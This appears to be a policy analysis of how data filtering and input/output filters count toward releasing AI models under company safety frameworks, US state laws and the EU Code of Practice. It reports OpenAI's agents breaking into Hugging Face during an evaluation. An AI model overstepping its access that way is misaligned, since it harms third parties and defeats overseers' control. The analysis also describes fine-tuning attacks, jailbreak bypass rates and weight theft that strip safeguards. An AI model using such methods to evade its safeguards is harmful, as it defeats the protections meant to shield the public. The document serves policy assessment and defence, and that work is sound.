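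The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke the post-training defences but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

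O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run one could continue for longer at little extra cost. The researchers expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on, since the dataset used in the study and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum would put off a lone amateur but would hardly deter a state programme with its own biologists.

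Two follow-ups in 2026 used medicine as the unwanted subject, because small models learn too little about weapons to measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one. This is evidence against the worry that a model has to know a subject to refuse it.

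Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a less reassuring result with a model of about a billion weights whose training data they had stripped of medical documents. Training it on about 100,000 tokens of medical text was enough to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They then combined the filtering with active suppression, in which one step after every 50 ordinary training steps pushed the model away from predicting the removed documents. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. An attacker would still need only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train the model.

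One set of filtered models resisted 300 million tokens and another gave way after 100,000, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions about biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tested how well theirs predicted the next token of medical articles. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer questions about medicine. The models also differed in size, and the unfiltered model that Glarou and Jaggi used for comparison was small too. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that data filtering in general can resist 300 million tokens.

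### What data filtering cannot do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding a post-training defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, largely prevented this. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. They note that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much, but this is less reassuring if the model can search the web better than that person can.

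Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably produce a model that resists writing it, perhaps because insulting someone requires no specialist knowledge. Hacking poses another difficulty, since attacking a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as defending it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

The results may not carry over to large commercial models either. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found the filtering used for gpt-oss, the open-weight models the company released in August 2025, ineffective. Developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

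### What developers report

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families of 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, in anything from a few sentences to a full section. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its own model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The other developers may have done more than they reported, but an assessor can't credit unreported work.

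OpenAI's test suits open-weight models because it doesn't depend on a filter. The company trained gpt-oss further for biological and cyber misuse, and Bengio and colleagues report that the resulting versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability. However, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biology knowledge. OpenAI also concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

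When a developer does report filtering its training data, the filtering may be much milder than what O'Brien and colleagues tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the developer's safety work into data filtering and safety training. The filtering removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and the developer promises detection tailored to individual harms in the future. An assessor who saw only "training data filtered for safety" might credit Beam with lacking knowledge of weapons, even though the developer had not tried to filter that knowledge out.

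### Crediting the service and crediting the weights

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can put a filter in front of the model, as OpenAI does with its closed ones. Whoever controls access can, as Zhang explains, update the filters, watch for misuse, cut off a user or shut the system down, but these measures don't work on a downloaded copy.

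An assessor could therefore count the filter when assessing the hosted service but not when assessing the downloadable weights. Tse and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They would judge a closed model as its provider intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but judge open weights by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of them through fine-tuning. An ability that is acceptable behind a filter may then be too dangerous to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for analysing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, and the EU's code of practice tells developers to consider their release strategy when choosing safeguards.

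A filter on a hosted service deserves less credit once the model's weights are public, because a user it blocks can download the model and run it without the filter. How much less depends on how hard the model is to run. If it fits on a laptop, a host's filter stops little beyond casual misuse. The largest open models need expensive hardware and considerable skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Everyone else needs a host, so filters on hosting services could prevent substantial harm, provided that blocked users can't switch to a host without one. Any credit belongs to the company that runs the filter, and the developer can't count it as mitigation for the weights themselves.

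Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how one assessment can follow the other. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While Z.AI controlled all access, an assessor could reasonably have counted any filters the company ran. From the day Z.AI published the weights, the assessor should have stopped counting those filters for the downloadable model. The company can't withdraw the weights if its evaluations turn out to be wrong.

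Releasing one more model can add little risk if equally capable weights are already available, and a developer might object that these concerns then don't matter. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

The problem can also affect closed models, because someone could steal their weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The credit for a filter on a closed model therefore also depends on how well the company guards the weights.

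## How company safety frameworks use filters to justify release

Developers have usually counted a filter as reducing risk before a regulator looks at it. Large developers do this under a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards before release. Twelve companies published one after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

### From a dangerous ability to a release

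The company first names an ability that worries it, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which that ability would become seriously dangerous. It then tests each new model against that level. A model below the level can be released with ordinary safeguards. If a model reaches it, the company must add stronger safeguards, and it releases the model once someone decides those safeguards are good enough.

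A filter matters only at the last step, since the model behind it is still over the threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete version of this reasoning. The company would pair a measure of danger with a measure of control. It might commit to keeping the filter's bypass rate below 1% during a week of expert attacks if the model scores above 60% on a virology test without the filter. It would explain why a 1% bypass rate keeps the risk below the most it would accept, and it would withhold the model if the filter missed that target.

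Few companies state the maximum risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated limit ends up defining acceptable risk by the safeguards it happens to choose. For a filter, the standard would then be whatever bypass rate the company can currently achieve.

### Four companies' rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all count filters or similar monitoring in favour of releasing a model, but some promise more than others about how well these safeguards work.

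Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the most specific promise about filters. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and threat monitoring. The filter standard is a real but modest minimum, since four members of the public got past an early version of those classifiers in February 2025. It is also hard to check. A filter can do better than another on one test and worse on the next, so "at least as robust" means little without a specified test.

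Anthropic sets a more demanding goal for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. As part of that argument, they should show that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it can't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

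GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought all developers should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could be true, but under the new policy a weak filter no longer automatically stops a release.

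OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says the company won't deploy a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm", the phrase it later used about Astra. The framework lists refusal training, monitoring and restricted access among the possible safeguards, and red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers) and jailbreak tests among the possible evidence that they work. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The criticism seems fair, because two careful people could look at the same bypass rate and disagree about whether the safeguards meet the standard.

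The April 2025 version had a larger gap at Critical, its highest danger level. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and said it would halt development until it had. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Astra approached Critical in cybersecurity. Astra would be the first model to test the rules being revised. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, and released the model two days later.

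The breach in Constantin's title also shows a limit of the safeguards these frameworks credit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes its "production safeguards at the time would have prevented" the incident. If so, the safeguards that justified giving customers access gave no protection during an internal test, where they weren't applied. OpenAI paused some training, including work related to Astra, while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

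Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one for misuse needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to release. The company says the aim is to show that risks "have been reduced to manageable levels". Possible safeguards include safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, and detecting and fixing jailbreaks.

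Only xAI sets a numerical condition for release. Its August 2025 framework listed filters alongside refusal training and standing instructions to the model, and allowed release only if the system answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version compared | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Safeguards that count | Filters, access controls, jailbreak rewards, threat monitoring | Refusal training, monitoring, restricted access | Safety training, monitoring, account action, jailbreak fixes | Refusal training, standing instructions, filters |
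| Evidence of effectiveness | Risk analysis that discusses how well safeguards work | Safeguards report, using red-teaming and jailbreak tests | Safety case, using red-teaming and automated tests | Share of restricted queries answered |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance body | The company, with designated "risk owners" |
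| Numerical bar for misuse safeguards | None | None | None | Below 5% |

A numerical target doesn't guarantee strong protection. Anthropic's first filters would have met a target of one in 20 in the company's automated test, yet people got past them in the public challenge. xAI's own record is worse, since most of FAR.AI's expert attacks on Grok 4.5 worked across at least one whole subject. This doesn't prove that xAI missed its target, because xAI chooses which restricted queries it counts, but it does show that a system could meet the target on ordinary requests and still be easy to break deliberately. Still, a numerical target gives outsiders something to check, unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimize."

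At all four companies, the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough work for the company or sit on its board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and then tell the board. The board and a separate trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models also being risky. Anthropic requires an outside review in some cases, but the reviewer comments on the decision and can't block it.

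The companies also set the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the policy. Such changes can be justified, since early thresholds were often guesses. But an assessor who accepts a company's finding that its filter is adequate also accepts the company's definition of what is dangerous.

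### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first switched on its extra protections against biological and chemical weapons on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. These protections were part of "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) under the company's policy at the time. The policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

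In one test, Anthropic asked small groups of people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and that five times would mean significant extra risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but each group had only about ten people, so the true figure could easily have been higher than that.

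Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It applied the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42% in the same test and was released on the same day without these protections.

The policy required Anthropic to show through red-teaming that realistic attackers would be very unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. Anthropic argued that filters on inputs and outputs would make jailbreaks harder to find, that monitoring and a reward scheme would uncover the ones people did find, and that staff would then repair the filters. It aimed these measures at long, step-by-step help with a weapon, and accepted that an occasional harmful answer might get through. This was a sensible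 claim, because after the public challenge three months earlier Anthropic could not promise that nobody would ever beat the filters.

The filters let Anthropic release Opus 4 while it continued to study how dangerous the model was. Without them, it would have had to prove that the model was below the threshold or withhold it. This is a reasonable use of a filter, because proving that a model *can't* do something is difficult, and waiting for proof delays access to a model with many harmless uses. But it also made the filter more important, since nobody then had to settle whether the model was above the threshold. If the capability test was wrong, only the safeguards could stop a novice from using the model to help make a weapon.

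Anthropic put numbers on the increase in ability that would worry it, but set no maximum bypass rate for the filters. Their standard was only "very unlikely", or similar wording. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also revised the policy, narrowing the range of insiders that its defences against theft had to stop. This mattered for the filters too, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them.

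OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, according to its later account of its cybersecurity precautions. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on the web, as having reached that threshold, although it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

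### When the filters weren't good enough

In 2025, filters allowed Anthropic to release a model. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

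In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay that, unlike the pause in general release, does not depend on the filters. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend.

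The words "more capable models" matter here, because Anthropic continued to sell its existing models. A filter can be good enough for one model and inadequate for the next without getting any worse. As a rough guide, the harm to expect from misuse is

N × b × h

where N is the number of serious attempts, b is the bypass rate and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. If a new model makes each success three times as harmful, the bypass rate has to fall to a third of its old value to keep the total the same. The formula is crude, since one universal jailbreak can make many attempts succeed together, but it explains why an assessor can't carry a filter's credit over from one model to the next.

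The pause is some of the best evidence in favour of crediting filters. Anthropic had become a public company less than two weeks before the essay appeared and had strong commercial reasons to launch new models. It says it accepted the delay because its filters had fallen short. If filters never counted towards release, improving them wouldn't bring a launch closer, and developers would have less reason to spend money on them. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model for four months for safety.

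It is weaker evidence that companies can be left to judge for themselves how much their filters reduce risk. Anthropic chose the standard, found that its filters fell short, and will decide when they meet it. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "the standard that we believe more capable models require" whether the filters missed by a lot or a little, or how much they will have to improve. If a company quietly lowered its standard instead, it would look the same to outsiders as one whose filters had improved enough to pass.

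Earlier that year, the US government had disagreed with Anthropic about the same kind of judgment. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic released the model. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that three days later the government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone.

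The government's letter didn't give details, but Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the bypass that Amazon researchers found and that led to the order. The demonstration turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. By Anthropic's standard, which focused on universal jailbreaks, this was a small failure, but the government evidently thought it serious enough to withdraw the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that access returned in July, after Anthropic added a filter against the technique. Anthropic can fairly complain that the government held it to an unwritten standard, but most of the standards that companies use to judge themselves are also unwritten.

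### Grading the frameworks

In the study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks. All of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They based their 65 weighted criteria on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion, giving supporting quotations and an explanation for each of the 780 scores.

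The companies scored poorly, from 8% overall for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for "risk treatment", the part that covers mitigations, was 21%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, both overall and for mitigations, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Every company could therefore have scored higher by making promises that others in the industry had already made. This is true even if, as AI companies could object, it's unfair to compare them with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

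A mitigation score of 21% reflects what a company promised in writing, not the share of attacks its filters stop. Risk treatment covers filters, refusal training and monitoring, as well as protection against theft of the weights and ways of demonstrating safety. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its promises. A company with excellent filters and a vague document would score badly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it has since rewritten.

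Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, or wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause. They also tended to promise to develop mitigations without specifying them in advance. An outsider reading such a document can't predict whether the company would release a model whose filter has a 5% bypass rate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' own use than as a way for others to hold companies to account.

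### What California and New York require

Lawmakers have nevertheless built on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it applies mitigations to catastrophic risks, how it reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model, and how it uses outside parties to assess whether they work. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons.

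SB 53 sets no minimum standard for mitigations. A developer doesn't have to use a filter, keep its bypass rate below a set level or publish the rate it has measured. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same model. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that covers their mitigations and how they assess them. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a kind of minimum standard, because a company with a bad enough filter could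 have broken the law even if it had documented the filter well. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that removed the ban.

Because these laws hold companies to their own promises, they can make precise promises risky. If xAI writes that Grok will answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and it answers two in 20, the breach is clear. If OpenAI writes that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, the state first has to argue about what "sufficiently" means, so a cautious lawyer would recommend that wording. This invites checkbox compliance, in which a company publishes the required description and follows it exactly but never commits to a filter that works.

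One provision of SB 53, however, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised a 1% bypass rate when its own tests showed 20% could therefore violate this provision, even though a 20% rate would be legal if the developer made no claim about it.

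Neither law makes a published framework a safe harbour against lawsuits over harm. Amodei wants the same to be true of any federal law. He writes that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly agrees with in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A court could then still ask whether a company took reasonable care when it relied on a filter, even if the company had published everything the state required.

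## The EU AI Act: filters are accepted if they withstand attack

California and New York mostly hold developers to their own written promises. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and applies in stages, also sets requirements for the safeguards themselves. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loan applications, must reduce risk in a fixed order. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can choose their own mix of safeguards, including filters, if it withstands attack.

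### Design first for high-risk systems

Article 9(5) of the Act sets the order in which a provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must address risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce them through the system's design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds mitigation and control measures for the risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it provides information about the system to the organisations that will use it and, where appropriate, trains them. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Safety rules for machinery and other industrial products use a similar order.

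This appears to rank external filters below changes to the model. But Article 9(5) applies to the whole AI *system*, which can include filters as well as a model. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model. It adds one filter that removes applicants' names and photographs from the model's input, and another that blocks rejection letters mentioning a person's age. The firm could reasonably say that the first filter is part of the design, because the model never receives the information. The second looks more like an added control, since it catches a mistake the model has already made. The firm might also argue that it can't feasibly retrain a model it doesn't own. Article 9(5) doesn't mention filters, so regulators and courts will have to decide how far to accept these arguments.

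They won't have to decide soon. Most high-risk systems were due to come under Article 9 in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed this in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### No fixed order for the most capable models

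Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 55 doesn't mention filters or rank one kind of mitigation above another.

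One possible reason for the difference is that a recruitment tool has a single purpose, so its provider can leave out any ability the tool doesn't need. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this as easily, because an ability that one person could use to cause harm may be useful to another.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out in much more detail what a developer should do. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that matters for filters. Meta is not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Following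 the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

### What the Code requires of a filter

Under the Code, a developer identifies its model's systemic risks, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it has to add mitigations and reassess the risks before releasing the model.

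Suppose a developer assesses a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon and finds the risk unacceptable. It adds the hypothetical filter from earlier, which blocks 95 of 100 harmful biology requests, and repeats the assessment. The filter can count as risk mitigation only in this second assessment.

Measure 5.1 allows the developer to rely on a filter. It lists eight examples of safety mitigations without ranking them. The first three are cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse. The others include opening access in stages and offering tools that other companies can use to reduce risk. The developer can leave the model's weights unchanged, provided its mitigations are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" given how it releases the model.

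The wording about release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer also has to consider people who fine-tune the model or run it without the filter. The Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. An open-weight developer could still present an optional companion filter as a tool for other companies, but it would struggle to show that the filter is robust against someone who leaves it out.

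Under Measure 4.1, the developer must leave a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for dangerous abilities that the tests missed or that emerge later, and for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If our developer would accept a bypass rate of 10% and has measured 5%, the true rate could be double the measured one and still be acceptable. But automatic rewording alone raised the bypass rate of Peking University's protein filter about 18-fold, more than that margin would cover. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

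Appendix 3.3 sensibly ties the amount of testing to how much the developer relies on the safeguard. If the model would be acceptable without the filter, light testing may be enough. If the case for release rests on the filter, the developer has to test it broadly and in depth, including against attackers. The developer also has to consider whether people have already got past the filter and how likely it is to become less effective. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 seven weeks before the Code appeared, and its case for release rested heavily on the model's safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, a similar release would call for especially thorough tests of those safeguards.

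In the Code, Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including time to design the test and analyse the results. A few extra days of testing can change the verdict on a filter, as they did in Anthropic's week-long public challenge.

Developers also need independent outside evaluators for these tests, with some exceptions. If a developer searches properly and can't find qualified ones, it can go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty.

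### The version without the filter

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Measure 7.3 requires this report to compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". Eliciting a model means trying to bring out everything it can do, for example by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts or giving it extra tools. The developer has to be at least as good at this as the attackers it is worried about. The difference between the two risk estimates is the reduction in risk that the developer attributes to its safeguards.

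The comparison can mislead if the developer doesn't elicit the model well. Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks, completes 50, fails 20 and refuses 30. If the developer counts refusals as failures, the model scores 50%. If it counts them as successes, assuming the model could have done those tasks, the score is 80%. With a danger threshold of 60%, that choice determines whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the cautious choice, when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The Code requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable, but it doesn't prescribe how to score them.

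Developers can't avoid the comparison by defining the model as the product with its filter on, because the glossary's definition of "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the widely used ones, and versions of the most advanced ones with few or no mitigations. Under this definition, Anthropic would have to consider the less restricted Mythos 5 along with the public Fable 5.

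Because a thief could run the model without its filter, the Code also requires developers to protect the model from theft. They must defend at least against insiders and against criminal groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. They have to defend against state-backed thieves only if they expect them to attack.

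After release, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to both the most capable public version and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can run the same attacks on both versions, which outsiders rarely get to do. However, the version with the fewest safeguards may lack refusal training as well as filters, so the difference in results would measure the combined effect of all the missing safeguards. To isolate the filter's effect, evaluators would also need a version with refusal training but no filter, which the Code doesn't specifically require developers to provide.

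The developer must also keep the Model Report current. Measure 7.2 requires it to list foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For a filter, an obvious condition is that someone publishes a universal jailbreak. If that happens, the developer must update the report within a reasonable time. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its case, it must finish a new assessment before the change reaches users. Versions with different mitigations count as versions of the model, so greatly weakening a filter could plausibly be such a change. A small adjustment to the threshold probably wouldn't be, and many small adjustments could add up to a weak filter without any one of them requiring a new report.

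### How much developers decide for themselves

The Code is stricter about measuring danger than about measuring protection. Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable tiers of danger based on what a model can do. For the safeguards that each tier would require, the developer's framework needs only "a high-level description". A company could satisfy that part of the Code by writing that any model scoring above 60% on a virology test will get "robust input and output filters", without stating how often attacks get past them.

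It would still have to show later that the filters were "sufficiently robust", and the Code sets no number for that either. The glossary is of limited help because it defines an "appropriate" measure only as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something newer. "Best practice" is what developers of these models accept as the best available method, so the companies whose filters the AI Office assesses help set the standard for that assessment.

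A standard based on what other companies do can still be useful when one company falls far behind. The AI Office could reasonably ask xAI why Grok 4.5's safeguards are robust enough when, by FAR.AI's estimates, those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cost at least 240 times as much to break. But if every company's filters were equally weak, comparing them wouldn't show that they were weak.

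The Code also does not require developers to report false-positive rates. It encourages methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but only in the introductory recitals. The AI Office could therefore receive equally good bypass rates for a precise filter and for one that blocks nearly every biology question.

Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. They have to justify their criteria, but as Martino Lena points out, the Code leaves room for discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. They choose their outside evaluators too. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Other evaluators may be good, but this institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to December 2025. A developer that leaves out such an experienced attacker should have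 to explain why the remaining tests are hard enough.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release. Developers send it the Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they have sent an interim version. Three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, objected in an open letter in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The public can check even less, because developers publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive details.

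### The exception for "similarly safe" models

Some models get lighter treatment. Under Appendix 2, a developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" that has already been through the full process, or that was on the market before the Code appeared. It must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

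- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The developer then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The developer still has to test its own safeguards.

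This saves effort on models that add little danger, such as a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It works less well for filters, because benchmark scores measure what a model can do, and two models with identical scores can have filters of very different strength. The condition about mitigations is meant to cover such differences, but it applies only to those the developer knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect. Outside attackers are often the ones who find differences in filter strength, as happened with one of Anthropic's newer filter designs.

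A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if someone breaks its filter and shows that its risks were not acceptable. The newer model's developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. The developer must still act on risks it knows to be unacceptable, but outsiders might not test the newer model's safeguards for six months after the older model's safeguards failed.

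The exception probably matters least for the most worrying models, because a new flagship usually scores higher than any earlier model in at least some dangerous subjects and so can't qualify in those subjects.

### Whether fixed numbers would work better

A maximum bypass rate in the Code would limit this discretion. Martino Lena criticises how much the Code leaves to developers but thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target because the technology changes so fast. The drafters had similar concerns, and in the recitals they called for regular updates as models improve and for interpreting the Code according to its purpose so that it stays relevant.

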